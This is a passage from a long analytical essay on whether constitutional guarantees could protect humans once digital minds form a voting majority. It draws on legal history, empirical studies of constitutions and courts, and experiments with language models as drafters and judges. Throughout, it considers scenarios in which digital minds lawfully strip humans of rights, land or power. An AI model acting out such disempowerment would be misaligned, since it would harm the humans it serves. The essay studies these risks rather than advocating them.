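A digital majority might uphold the law among themselves and still ignore the guarantee to humans, because societies have often applied the law carefully to some people and denied it to others. Courts in the American South, for example, generally enforced contracts between white people while slavery was legal. A law could distinguish organic bodies from computers at least as easily as it could draw the distinctions those societies used. Uploads might blur the line, especially in the first generation, when many would have living parents, spouses or children. Those ties would matter less as minds with no human past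 came to outnumber the uploads.

If Hanson is right, humans should use the same courts, banks and property law as digital minds wherever possible. This is in tension with the case for entrenching a short list of human protections, because the more clearly a constitution separates human rights from other rights, the more easily a majority can remove them without alarming anyone else. A guarantee that no person may lose their property without compensation would give humans more allies than one that covered only human property.

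Fear of setting a precedent might also discourage a breach. Each time officials defy a clear constitutional text, other people have less reason to expect anyone to follow it. Levinson accepts this argument up to a point. But Americans have greatly expanded the powers of their federal government and president without changing the text, and they have kept the benefits of a shared constitution. People also base their expectations on court decisions and established practice, so the system can withstand a good deal of creative interpretation.

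A lawful repeal would do even less damage, because digital voters who removed the human protections by the required supermajority would show that the amendment rules worked. Precedent would therefore protect humans better against digital officials, who would have to defy the law openly, than against a digital electorate that could change it.

### Conscience, learned or designed

So far, this section has assumed that digital minds would keep their promises only when doing so benefited them. In *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, Chafetz replies to Levinson that moral duty also helps explain why powerful groups accept limits. He draws on an Aristotelian account of politics that influenced the framers of the US Constitution. On this view, citizens may feel obliged to follow the community's judgment of the public good, even when they would have chosen differently.

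Levinson had already doubted that moral duty alone could explain why people obey the law. Most laws carry penalties, which suggests that lawmakers do not trust conscience alone to make people comply. People with strong consciences may also value something else above the law. Abraham Lincoln put saving the Union ahead of constitutional limits on the presidency, and many people still think he was right.

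Conscience could protect humans even if *L* were zero. If the majority considered breaking its promise as bad as losing *M*, it would keep the promise whenever *M* was at least as large as *G*, even if nobody could retaliate.

The duty Chafetz describes could restrain a faction that wanted to defy the constitution, but it offers less protection if an overwhelmingly digital community lawfully decides that the public good requires taking the humans' land. In that case, humans may need digital minds to feel bound by the promise itself, or to care about the people they made it to.

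Designers might be able to create digital minds that obey a guarantee they could ignore. Shulman and Bostrom's proposed supermajority of minds that want to uphold human protections would, in effect, give most voters a high *M* from the start. Unlike fear of other factions or respect for precedent, designed values could protect humans even if digital minds all agreed with one another and had nothing to fear.

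A mind that valued the promise would have a reason to pass that value on to its successors. If humans took only a tiny share of resources, it would also give up little by keeping the promise, so rivals that didn't value it would gain little advantage. But if designers specified the wrong value, every copy would share the error. Humans would also have to trust whoever designed the next generation, and would need some way to check that a mind had the values its maker claimed.

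Goldstein and Salib suggest that when AIs reproduce, the law could require makers to install basic liberal values in the new minds, or to introduce random ideological variation among them. Variation would serve the same purpose as Madison's large republic, which he hoped would contain so many competing interests that no stable majority would unite to oppress anyone. A population of near-identical minds would undo that protection, however good its values seemed at first. The two rules are compatible if all the minds share a commitment to the guarantee but differ on most other things.

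A recent experiment provides a little evidence on what AI systems write into a constitution when nobody asks them to protect humans. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models from six families draft constitutions for an imaginary nation of AI agents in a virtual world. In each session, a single model played all the delegates, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. The delegates proposed articles, debated them and voted on each clause. Half of the sessions also had an authoritarian delegate, and humans could enter the virtual world in half of the sessions. The 40 sessions produced 627 clauses.

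Provisions about humans appeared in 9 of the 20 sessions in which humans could enter and in 4 of the 20 in which they could not. Only 33 clauses mentioned humans. Google's Gemini wrote 18 and a model from the French company Mistral wrote 9. Clauses on ending an AI agent's existence appeared in 38 of the 40 sessions.

This is weak evidence about how AI systems would treat humans in a mixed community, because the experiment did not ask them to design one. The instructions described humans as visitors at most and left them out of the list of rights and duties to cover, which Ricaud and Galushko think can explain the result. Some of the models were also fairly light, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small. The experiment does support Ricaud and Galushko's practical warning that people who want AI drafters to protect humans must tell them to.

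The drafts also repeated the fault that Madison found in the state constitutions. Even when protecting other AIs, the AI delegates mostly wrote rights that nobody in particular had to enforce. Of the 86 clauses on ending an agent, only 18 specified who could do it. Another 27 required due process or a judicial procedure but named no judge.

### When the state no longer needs its people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that states look after their citizens partly because they need them. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and people who can withhold their work can demand something in return. If AI systems did this work, governments could tax AI profits instead and would have little reason to keep their citizens represented. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such taxes could keep people from starving,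 but think humans would still lose influence as AI systems made more of the economy's decisions and controlled more of its money.

If this is right, much of the *L* that has protected human minorities came from their usefulness. Constitutions may have received credit for restraint that came from a shortage of workers or soldiers. Respect for fellow citizens may also have grown partly out of needing them, in which case it could fade when they are no longer needed.

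Goldstein and Salib think this pessimism underrates liberal institutions. They point out that Karl Marx saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism but did not foresee how markets and democratic welfare states would counter them. They expect democracies to adapt again and to continue supplying public goods, making promises of redistribution credible, letting voters remove bad rulers and helping groups with different values compromise. They expect democracy to become less useful only for pooling information.

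Goldstein and Salib first reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* that voters do not want to starve. If AI displaced most workers, they argue, most voters would demand redistribution, and the money they received would keep them the main customers of the AI economy. Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with rentier states, such as the Gulf oil monarchies, that live on income from natural resources. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, who holds that a true rentier state gets its income mainly from abroad and needs only a few people to collect it. A government that taxed privately owned AI systems, they argue, would instead depend on the citizens who owned them, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production.

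They add that people might still earn high wages even if AI systems were better at everything, because those systems might be too busy with more valuable work to do the rest. But they accept that this would reverse if AI systems and humans competed for the same scarce necessities, such as energy.

These replies are persuasive where humans still have the votes and own the machines, but under a digital majority humans might do neither. Goldstein and Salib themselves mention a possible world in which billions of AI agents own themselves and sell their own labour. In that world, the taxpayers whose strike would hurt the government would be digital, and so would most of the voters politicians had to please.

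Humans might still benefit from what digital voters wanted. Goldstein and Salib draw on selectorate theory, which explains government spending by the number of supporters a leader needs. A leader who depends on a few generals can make each of them rich, but one who needs millions of voters does better to provide things everyone can share. Humans could share some of these things without a vote. But digital voters might care a lot about electricity and cooling and very little about clean air or edible crops.

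The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson tried to explain why Britain's elite gave poorer people the vote in the nineteenth century. When revolution threatened, the rich could offer to share their wealth, but the poor knew that the rich might withdraw the offer once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote made the promise credible, because a vote is hard to take back.

Levinson objects that this explanation does not explain how the poor stayed powerful enough to defend their votes if they could not stay powerful enough to defend redistribution. The problem would be worse for humans under a digital majority, because they might lose the ability to revolt altogether, whereas support for revolution among the poor rises and falls.

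Goldstein and Salib give two answers to the worry that nobody will be able to revolt. Powerful weapons may become so cheap that governments have more reason to fear ordinary citizens, and poor AI agents with goals of their own may also demand redistribution. The first answer would make humans safer only by putting everyone in danger. The second is more hopeful, since it would give humans digital allies with the same interest in taxing the rich. But an income that kept a digital mind running might not be enough to feed a person.

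Goldstein and Salib also worry about mass-produced voters. Besides limits on copying, they suggest denying the vote to systems that only do what their owners tell them, or capping AI systems' combined share of the vote. They think everyone should prefer such rules if gaming the vote would be expensive and uncertain and would risk destroying shared benefits.

That is a good reason for digital factions to restrain each other, but it is a reason to protect humans only while nobody knows who will end up with the majority. Once digital minds held most of the votes, they could keep the limits on one another's copying and abolish the cap on their combined share. Humans would therefore have to secure their place in the bargain before power shifted, and digital minds would have to keep losing something by excluding them afterwards.

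## How have written rights fared for people who could not enforce them?

Humans might win a written guarantee of their rights while they still had the votes to demand one. Its value would then depend on whether officials honoured it once humans could no longer enforce it. Studies comparing constitutional promises with government behaviour in most of the world's countries give a weak minority little reason to trust the text alone.

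In "Sham Constitutions" (2013), the law professors David Law and Mila Versteeg studied 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010. They looked for 15 rights, which they sorted into personal integrity rights (such as freedom from torture), civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. They gave each country up to one point for each right it promised, depending on how well it honoured that right in practice, then divided the total by the number of rights promised. A country that promised ten rights, fully honoured four and half-honoured two would score 0.5.

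The measure is better at identifying countries that break their constitutional promises than countries that treat people badly. In I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012), Law explained that the worst scores go to countries that promise a lot and deliver little, while a country that promises little cannot score too badly, however it behaves. Sudan had the worst score, followed closely by Zimbabwe.

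In a 2018 interview with the University of Virginia, Versteeg said that only 12.3% of countries whose constitutions prohibit torture fully honour the ban. The equivalent shares were 22.9% for the right to a fair trial and 26.7% for freedom of expression. A country that falls short of full compliance may still treat most people decently. The figures also don't show that written rights are useless, because these governments might have behaved worse without them.

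### When the text makes a difference

Adam Chilton and Versteeg studied what a written right adds in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), using data on 194 countries from 1946 to 2016, a survey of 200 constitutional experts and case studies in five countries. As Dyevre (2023) explains in *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, they tracked violations of a particular right in the years before and after countries added it to their constitutions. They then compared these countries with others that had lacked the right or left their constitutions unchanged over an 11-year period. If respect for the right improved equally in both groups, the new text was probably not the cause.

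Chilton and Versteeg tested whether countries respected eight rights more after writing them into their constitutions. They found no improvement for free speech, free movement, education, healthcare or the ban on torture. They did find improvement for freedom of religion and the rights to form unions and political parties. Their earlier paper, *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions* (2015), used data corrected for biases in previous measures and also found no evidence that torture bans reduce torture.

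The three successful rights all protect organisations. In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, Chilton and Versteeg argue that organisations help citizens agree on when to resist and trust one another to do so, the two requirements in Weingast's model. A union or a church already has leaders, members and a reason to resist when the government attacks it. Freedom from torture belongs to everyone, so no existing organisation depends on it for survival.

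After the Soviet Union fell, many religious groups formed in Russia, and their resistance helped to delay comprehensive restrictions on them until 2016. Free speech, by contrast, declined almost immediately. Chilton and Versteeg therefore compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, because such rights slow a repressive government but cannot stop a determined one.

Humans could form organisations too, but a human church or union would lack much of the leverage of Russia's religious groups, which could lobby, back the political opposition and bring their followers out to protest. Under a digital majority, a human organisation could publicise abuses and go to court, but it could not threaten to swing an election or hold a disruptive strike. It would do better if digital minds also belonged to it.

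Appeals to the constitution may not win over many other voters. Chilton and Versteeg told some Turkish respondents that a ban on Wikipedia violated their constitution's free speech clause, and told some Americans that torturing terrorist suspects violated the Bill of Rights. Neither message made much difference to support for the policy.

The evidence is observational, and Dyevre warns against treating it as settled until other researchers replicate it. The eight rights also leave out some that humans would need most, including the rights to life, property, equal treatment and a fair trial.

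A longer list of rights might even make matters worse. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (2025), Chilton and Versteeg examined 96 cases in which a country adopted a new constitution. In the quarter of cases with the most rights, human rights scores afterwards were about a third of a standard deviation lower than in the rest. Chilton and Versteeg think long lists let officials excuse violating one right in the name of another. Vladimir Putin's government, for example, used the protection of children and of religious feeling to justify restrictions on speech. Chilton and Versteeg admit that they cannot prove the longer lists caused the lower scores.

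If they are right, the case for a short list of human protections is stronger. A digital government with a long bill of rights could seize farmland to build power stations and say it was protecting other citizens' right to subsistence. Human drafters may still find a short list hard to accept. Before Chile's 2022 referendum, Chilton and Versteeg surveyed more than 4,000 people about a draft constitution with one of the longest lists of rights in the world. Most planned to vote against it, but respondents still thought more rights were better.

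All these scores describe whole countries, so they can fail to show that a government respects most people's rights but ignores those of one group. The United States did this for almost a century.

### The American South, 1877–1965

After the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment (1868) made Black Americans citizens and promised everyone the equal protection of the laws. The Fifteenth (1870) barred the states and the federal government from denying anyone the vote because of race. Both are still in the Constitution, but the federal army enforced them only for a time. In 1871, President Ulysses Grant sent troops against the Ku Klux Klan in South Carolina. In 1877, his successor, Rutherford Hayes, withdrew the soldiers who were protecting the last Republican state governments in the South.

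Black southerners lost the vote in stages. In Louisiana, riots and violence marked the elections of 1878 and 1884, and in 1879 Black members of one local governing board had to resign at gunpoint, according to *The Louisiana Story*. Even so, its figures show that registered Black voters still slightly outnumbered white ones in 1888. Black registration collapsed ten years later, according to figures for 1900 from 64 Parishes, an online encyclopedia of Louisiana.

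| Date | Registered Black voters | Registered white voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 |
| 1897 | about 130,300 | 164,088 |
| 1 January 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |

Most of the fall in Black voter registration happened before Louisiana changed its constitution in 1898. An 1896 law made everyone register again, and the number of registered white voters also fell by more than half. The new constitution set an education or property test but exempted men who could have voted on 1 January 1867, along with their sons and grandsons. Almost no Black man in the South could vote on that date. White registration recovered, while Black registration kept falling and reached 598 in 1922.

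This "grandfather clause" did not mention race. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day May 12, 1898*, Thomas Semmes, who chaired the convention's judiciary committee, said the aim was white supremacy "to the extent to which it could be legally and Constitutionally done". The convention also let nine of twelve jurors convict in many serious cases, so that a few Black jurors could no longer block a verdict. It never put the new constitution to a popular vote. The delegates finished in about three months, far less time than the South African government later took to remove the Cape's Coloured voters.

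Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state that denied adult men the vote was supposed to lose a proportionate number of seats in the House of Representatives, but Congress never took away a seat. Even if humans wrote automatic penalties into their own guarantee, someone would still have to impose them.

Black voters also asked the courts for help. Jackson Giles had voted in Montgomery, Alabama, for years before registrars acting under the state's 1901 constitution turned him away. He sued on behalf of himself and more than 5,000 other Black residents of the county, and asked for an order to put them on the rolls. In the U.S. Supreme Court's report of *Giles v. Harris*, his lawyer argues that money could not compensate a man for losing his vote because of his race.

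In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled against Giles by six votes to three. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave two reasons in the majority opinion. If the whole registration system was a fraud, as Giles claimed, the Court could not cure it by adding more names to a fraudulent list. And if most white people in Alabama were determined to keep Black people from voting, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them". The Court could not send its own officers to supervise elections, he wrote, so relief would have to come from the people of the state or the political branches of the federal government.

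The first reason means that the more thoroughly a state corrupts its elections, the less a court can do about it. The second left the victims to seek help from the people who had wronged them or from a Congress that had lost interest. Holmes left open a claim for damages, but Giles lost that case too. Alabama's highest court reasoned that if the registration rules were void, the registrars had no power to register him, and if the rules were valid, the registrars had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court let the decision stand in 1904.

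The Supreme Court struck down grandfather clauses in 1915, long after Louisiana's had served its purpose. By then, officials had other ways to keep Black people from voting, such as poll taxes, literacy tests and primary elections open only to white voters.

Enforcement returned because power shifted outside the South. Between the First World War and the 1960s, millions of Black southerners moved to northern and western cities, where they could vote and presidential candidates competed for their support. During the Cold War, segregation also embarrassed a government that was trying to win allies in Africa and Asia. In the South, Black churches and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) organised lawsuits, boycotts and marches, which fits Chilton and Versteeg's finding about organisations. But organisations were also easy targets. Alabama kept the NAACP from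 operating in the state from 1956 to 1964, and the group needed the federal courts to return.

In 1957, Congress gave the Justice Department the power to sue over voting rights. In one such suit, *United States v. State of Louisiana*, a federal court ruled against the state, and Judge John Minor Wisdom (1963) wrote that a wall stood between registered voters and eligible Black citizens who were not registered. But suing one state or county at a time was slow. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests in much of the South and required certain states to get federal approval before changing their election rules. It also sent federal examiners to register voters, which supplied the officers that Holmes had said the Court lacked. According to the law professor Richard Pildes (2000), only 6.7% of eligible Black people in Mississippi were registered just before the Act. About 60% were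 registered two years later.

Black southerners waited 88 years for their written rights to be enforced, even though they had several advantages that humans under a digital majority might lack. White landowners and employers needed their labour. They could move to places where their votes counted, and a stronger government with its own army stood above the states that mistreated them. They were also numerous, making up nearly half of Louisiana's population in 1900, but this did not help them much. Humans living in one digital country might find a similar protector abroad, but if digital minds governed everywhere, humans would have no outside protector and nowhere to move.

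### Children

Unlike Black southerners, who helped to win back their own rights, young children need adults to act for them. Parents do most of this. When parents fail, a social worker can ask a court to remove the child, and the court can appoint a guardian to speak for the child in the case. Norway created the first national ombudsman for children in 1981, and many countries have since copied it. These officials can usually investigate complaints and criticise governments but cannot overrule them.

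Most of these proxies have strong motives to protect children. Parents usually love their children, and every judge and legislator was once a child. Society also needs children as its future workers, taxpayers and carers. Written rights probably protect children less than these motives do. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, yet children still dig for cobalt in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

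People who cannot enforce their own rights rely on others to do it for them, and this fails most badly when the person they rely on is the one doing the harm. In 1984, a father in Wisconsin beat his four-year-old son, Joshua DeShaney, so severely that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. Social workers had been recording signs of abuse for more than a year but left him in the home. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the county had not violated the Fourteenth Amendment. The majority held that the amendment limits what the state may do to people but does not generally require the state to protect them from one another.

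A guarantee for humans written in the same way would have the same gap. It might stop a digital government from killing humans but let it do nothing while a private company cut off their food. To close the gap, the guarantee would have to require the government to protect humans from private harm.

### People with severe cognitive disabilities

Adults with severe cognitive disabilities depend on guardians, who are often relatives but may also be professionals or public officials. A guardian chosen by the opposing side can leave them worse off than having none. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), another opinion by Holmes, the Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom a state institution had labelled "feeble-minded". The institution had arranged both her guardian and her lawyer. The lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had served on its board and called no witnesses for her. Historians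 doubt that she had an intellectual disability. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

Nazi Germany secretly murdered about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people in gas chambers by August 1941. That month, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon. He warned his congregation that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, it could also kill them when they grew old or came home from the war disabled. Hitler halted the gassings later that month, partly because of public unrest, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients by starvation and drugs. Galen's appeal to people's fear of being next did more to limit the killing than an appeal to law could have done in a dictatorship.

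Relatives have driven much of the progress since. In 1972, television footage showed residents of Willowbrook, a large state institution in New York, living naked and in filth. Parents sued, and in 1975 the state agreed to move most residents into the community. Congress responded that year by creating a system of federally funded independent advocates, who can now enter institutions, read records and sue on behalf of disabled people.

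Guardians still abuse their power. In 2010, the US Government Accountability Office examined 20 cases in which guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people in their care. These cases show why proxies need supervision, especially when the people they represent cannot easily complain. The office selected the cases, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such theft is.

Humans under a digital majority could still speak, testify and notice if their money went missing, but they would have difficulty keeping up with digital trustees. A trustee who thought a thousand times faster than a human client could carry out years' worth of transactions between two meetings. Humans would therefore need other digital minds to audit their trustees, and would need to choose those auditors themselves.

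### Animals in Germany

Germany added animal protection to Article 20a of its constitution in 2002. The article requires the state to protect animals through its laws, administration and courts, but it sets a goal for the state and gives animals no rights that they or anyone acting for them can claim in court. In 2019, the animal rights group PETA filed a constitutional complaint in the name of piglets to stop farmers from castrating them without anaesthetic. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear it.

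Someone else must therefore find a way to bring a case. In 2007, Bremen became the first German state to let recognised animal welfare associations sue. Several others followed, but federal law gives the associations no general right to sue. They act mostly out of sympathy and depend on donations, while farmers and meat companies have far more money at stake.

The article has had some effect. In 2010, after a challenge by the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, the Constitutional Court struck down rules on cages for laying hens. It did so on procedural grounds, because the ministry had not properly consulted its own animal welfare commission. In 2019, the country's highest administrative court held that profit alone could not justify killing male chicks at birth, but it let hatcheries continue until they had an alternative. Germany banned the practice from 2022. Hatcheries had been killing about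 45 million male chicks a year. The alternative, checking the sex of eggs before they hatch, adds only a few cents to the price of each egg.

Germany has a constitutional duty to protect animals, but its slaughterhouses still kill more than 40 million pigs a year. The duty has worked best where people had to give up little to fulfill it. That is encouraging for humans only if they want very little that digital minds also want, and only if the proxies who enforce humans' rights remain sympathetic.

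### Having been one of them

The four groups differ in what gave other people a reason to protect them.

| Group | Could they report abuse? | Did the majority need them alive? | Had its members been like them, or might they become so? | Could a stronger power step in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black southerners | Yes | Yes, as workers | No | Yes, the federal government |
| Children | Often not | Yes, as future adults | Yes, all had been | Yes, the state can overrule parents |
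| People with severe cognitive disabilities | Rarely | No | Yes, through injury, illness or age | Sometimes |
| Animals in Germany | No | Only until slaughter | No | Only within the limits of EU law |
| Humans under a digital majority | Yes | Probably not | Only uploads had been | Not if digital minds govern everywhere |

People with severe cognitive disabilities may be the most useful comparison, because the majority has little economic need for them and they usually cannot fight back. Yet most rich countries now spend large sums on their care. But voters who support that spending may have disabled relatives, and they know that a stroke or dementia could leave them in the same position. A digital mind designed from scratch would have no human parents or children and could never end up in an ageing organic body.

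Uploads would remember being human, so they could be good guardians while their ties to living people lasted. But an upload might come to regard its biological life as an illness it had recovered from, and conclude that the kindest thing for the remaining humans was to upload them too.

Digital minds that feared obsolescence or failing hardware might still support a law that provided honest guardians and a basic income for any mind, biological or digital, that could no longer manage its own affairs. They would lose interest if upgrades became cheap enough for every digital mind to keep up.

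## Would courts staffed by digital minds uphold human rights?

A guardian or auditor who catches officials breaking the guarantee will usually have to take them to court. A lawsuit protects humans only if judges are willing to rule for them and the losing officials are willing to obey. The Cape's Coloured voters had willing judges until the government packed the court, but Jackson Giles never had them.

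### Why judges might owe minorities special care

Judges in a democracy normally leave policy to the legislature, because voters who dislike a law can elect people to change it. The US Supreme Court took this approach in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), when it upheld a federal ban on shipping milk mixed with vegetable oil across state lines. But in the fourth footnote of his opinion, Justice Harlan Fiske Stone suggested an exception. He wrote that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might stop the ordinary political process from protecting them, and that judges might then need to review more strictly the laws that affect them.

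The law professor John Hart Ely turned the footnote into a theory of judicial review in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought judges should keep the political process fair rather than impose their own values. That meant keeping elections open and stepping in when a majority persistently shut out a minority. Ely was especially suspicious of laws in which legislators compare their own group favourably with another, since people easily overrate their own kind. A law in which a digital legislature declared humans too slow to manage land would be an obvious example.

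Another law professor, Bruce Ackerman, objected in 1985 that being discrete and insular often helps a minority. People who live close together and recognise one another can organise and bargain with their votes much more easily than scattered or hidden groups can. His objection has less force under a digital majority, because even well-organised humans would have few votes to bargain with.

Ely's reasoning also raises a doubt about his own remedy. If digital legislators overrate their own kind, digital judges may do the same.

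### How often judges defy a majority

The political scientist Robert Dahl asked in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957) whether the US Supreme Court protects minorities from national majorities. Opinion polls did not exist for most of the Court's history, so he treated a law that Congress had passed and the president had signed as the wish of the majority. In 167 years, the Court had struck down provisions of federal law in only 78 cases. In 40 of them, it ruled more than four years after Congress passed the law, when the majority behind it might already have fallen apart, so Dahl looked most closely at the other 38.

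| What happened after the ruling | Major policies | Minor policies |
|---|---|---|
| Congress and the president got their way in the end | 17 | 2 |
| Congress did nothing | 0 | 12 |
| Other or unclear | 6 | 1 |

The Court sometimes delayed policies for many years. Congress needed 12 years to secure compensation for injured dockworkers, 18 to impose an income tax and 25 to restrict child labour. But Dahl thought the justices could rarely delay a policy for more than a few years, because presidents choose justices who share their views and had appointed a new one every 22 months on average. At that rate, a lasting majority replaces five of the nine justices in a little over nine years.

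The Court's record on rights was worse. Dahl found no case in which it had struck down a federal law for violating the First Amendment, which covers speech and religion. He found about fifteen in which it had used constitutional rights to help a privileged group at the expense of a weaker one, such as slaveholders against slaves or employers against workers. Judges willing to defy a majority may therefore do so to protect a powerful group rather than a vulnerable one.

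Dahl's figures are old and leave out a lot. Casper (1976), in *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making*, looked at later decisions and at cases from states and localities, and concluded that the Court had more influence on national policy than Dahl allowed. The Court has also become much bolder towards Congress. Emenaker, in *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides*, reports that nearly a quarter of all the federal laws the Court had ever struck down were overturned while William Rehnquist was chief justice, from 1986 to 2005.

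Yet a court can strike down many laws without often defying the people in power. *Judicial Majoritarianism* (Hall and Ura, 2015) tracked every important federal law enacted from 1949 to 2008 and estimated how much support each had in the Congress sitting at the time. The US Supreme Court was less likely to strike down laws with more support, mostly because it didn't hear the challenges to them. The justices receive more than 8,000 petitions a year, usually accept fewer than 100, and vote in secret on which to take. They avoided challenging majorities mainly when Congress was ideologically distant from them, which suggests that they were motivated by fear of retaliation or defiance rather than by shared opinions.

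A digital court could fail humans without ever ruling against them, simply by declining to hear their cases. The constitution could require it to hear every serious claim that humans' constitutional rights have been violated and to publish its reasons, though digital judges could still rule for the majority.

Digital judges might also slow the turnover on the bench that Dahl relied on. A judge with life tenure who did not age could serve for centuries, so humans who helped choose the first digital judges might benefit from those choices long after losing the vote. The digital majority would then have a strong motive to add seats or impose a retirement age.

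### Insurance for parties that expect to lose

Governments sometimes tolerate courts that rule against them. The legal scholars Tom Ginsburg, in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), and Matthew Stephenson, in an article the same year, explain this as a kind of insurance. A party that expects to lose an election someday may accept limits on its own power so that its rivals will be bound by them too.

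Suppose a party expects to spend a share *x* of the time in opposition. An independent court costs it *k* a year while it governs, by blocking some of its plans, and saves it *b* a year in opposition, by restraining the other side. The party gains from having the court if

*xb* > (1 − *x*)*k*.

Suppose the court leaves a party 10 units worse off in each year it governs and 30 units better off in each year it is in opposition. The court is then worth keeping for any party that expects to be out of office more than a quarter of the time. Humans would never govern, so they would value the court more than anyone else, but they would have no power to give up in return for it.

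The history fits the theory fairly well. Ginsburg found that South Korea, where three evenly matched leaders negotiated a new constitution in 1987, created a stronger constitutional court than Taiwan, where one party dominated the transition to democracy. Levinson points out that American attacks on the Supreme Court came when one party felt secure, as Republicans did after the Civil War and Democrats in the 1930s.

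Digital factions that alternated in office would therefore have good reason to keep independent courts. But they could keep those courts for their own disputes and bar humans from using them. Congress did something similar in 1868. The army had arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, and Congress feared that the Supreme Court would use his case to strike down its policies in the South. Congress removed the Court's power to hear his appeal, and the justices accepted this and dismissed the case, while continuing to decide other people's cases.

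Humans would be safer if people judged a court by its whole record. Levinson notes that some progressive Democrats defended the Supreme Court in 1937, even though it was blocking economic laws they wanted, because they thought an independent court would also protect free speech and religion. A digital opposition might likewise tolerate rulings that favored humans rather than help the government weaken the court, especially if those rulings relied on rules that also protected the opposition.

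Stephenson adds the condition that judges must be fairly moderate, because parties would rather risk facing an unrestrained rival than live under a court that blocks everything they care about. This condition works against humans, since a court that ruled for them whenever they had a good case might lose the parties' tolerance, which it depends on.

### Do judges favour their own kind?

Human judges often favor members of their own group. Moses Shayo and Asaf Zussman studied Israeli small claims courts from 2000 to 2004, where chance largely determined whether an Arab or a Jewish judge heard a case. In *Judicial ingroup bias in the shadow of terrorism* (2011), they found that a claim was roughly 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to succeed if the judge belonged to the plaintiff's group. The bias was stronger where there had been more terrorism near the court in the previous year. Their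 later paper, *Conflict and the Persistence of Ethnic Bias* (2017), found that the bias had not generally faded by 2007–2010, although violence had fallen.

Juries can be just as partial. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, studied Florida felony trials between 2000 and 2010. When the jury pool was all white, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person.

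Some judges are much more biased than others. *The lifecycle of judicial bias*, by Yoresh and Zou, compares judges of the same court in India's criminal courts when they hear defendants of their own religion. Moving a case from a judge with fairly low bias to one with fairly high bias raised the chance of acquittal by 7.5 percentage points, nearly half the average acquittal rate.

Judges can also be biased against their own group. *Judges, Juveniles, and Ingroup Bias* (Depew, Eren and Mocan) found that young offenders in one US state were more likely to be locked up if the judge shared their race. So digital judges would not necessarily favour digital litigants. The Israeli results are still worrying, because they suggest that judges are least fair during the kind of conflict in which humans would most need fair judges.

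Digital minds designed from scratch might have no group loyalty, or their designers might give it to them. Some evidence already suggests a preference that could have similar effects. Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models choosing between products, films or academic papers tended to prefer those described by another language model to those described by a human. The models preferred a style of writing and were not deciding anyone's rights, but the same preference could put a human who argued their own case at a disadvantage.

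### What language models do as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but precedent did not, whereas GPT-4o, like law students who had taken part in the experiment, was influenced only by precedent. Changing GPT-4o's instructions did not make it behave like the judges.

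Newer models are similarly rigid. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Humans balanced the legal rule against what seemed fair. When the models were told to apply one, they largely ignored the other.

Models that play other roles can be more partisan. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gave models the profiles of various jurors and showed them controversial criminal cases. The models' first impressions persisted, and ideology or affinity often drove their decisions. Because the study assigned the profiles, this mainly shows that a model can act out loyalties when prompted to.

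Digital judges who follow the law regardless of sympathy might suit humans well if the text is clear, since a digital society might have little sympathy for humans. But the same judges would uphold a lawful amendment that removed the guarantee of human rights. India's Supreme Court had to go beyond the text to invent the basic structure doctrine, which a strict formalist would probably not have done. In South Africa, formalist reasoning helped the government once it had legally enlarged the Senate.

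Constitutions are also harder to apply mechanically than most law because they are old, vaguely worded and difficult to amend (Coan and Surden 2025). A judge would have no precedent for deciding whether cutting off electricity to humans' farms violates human dignity. Humans who expected formalist judges should therefore write their guarantee in precise terms, such as a minimum amount of food, land and power for each person.

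No model in these experiments had to choose between humans and its own kind, and none had property or power to lose. The opinions that models write are also hard to trust. In an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said it was unclear whether the reasons a model gives actually motivate its decision. Human judges can hide their motives too, but lawyers have long experience of detecting prejudice in people.

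### Nine copies of one judge

Human judges disagree, so a litigant who loses in one court has some chance of winning in another. Suppose each judge has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound human claim. If nine judges err independently, a majority of them will be wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand. If the nine are copies that reason identically, all of them will be wrong in one case in ten, and an appeal to nine more copies will produce the same result.

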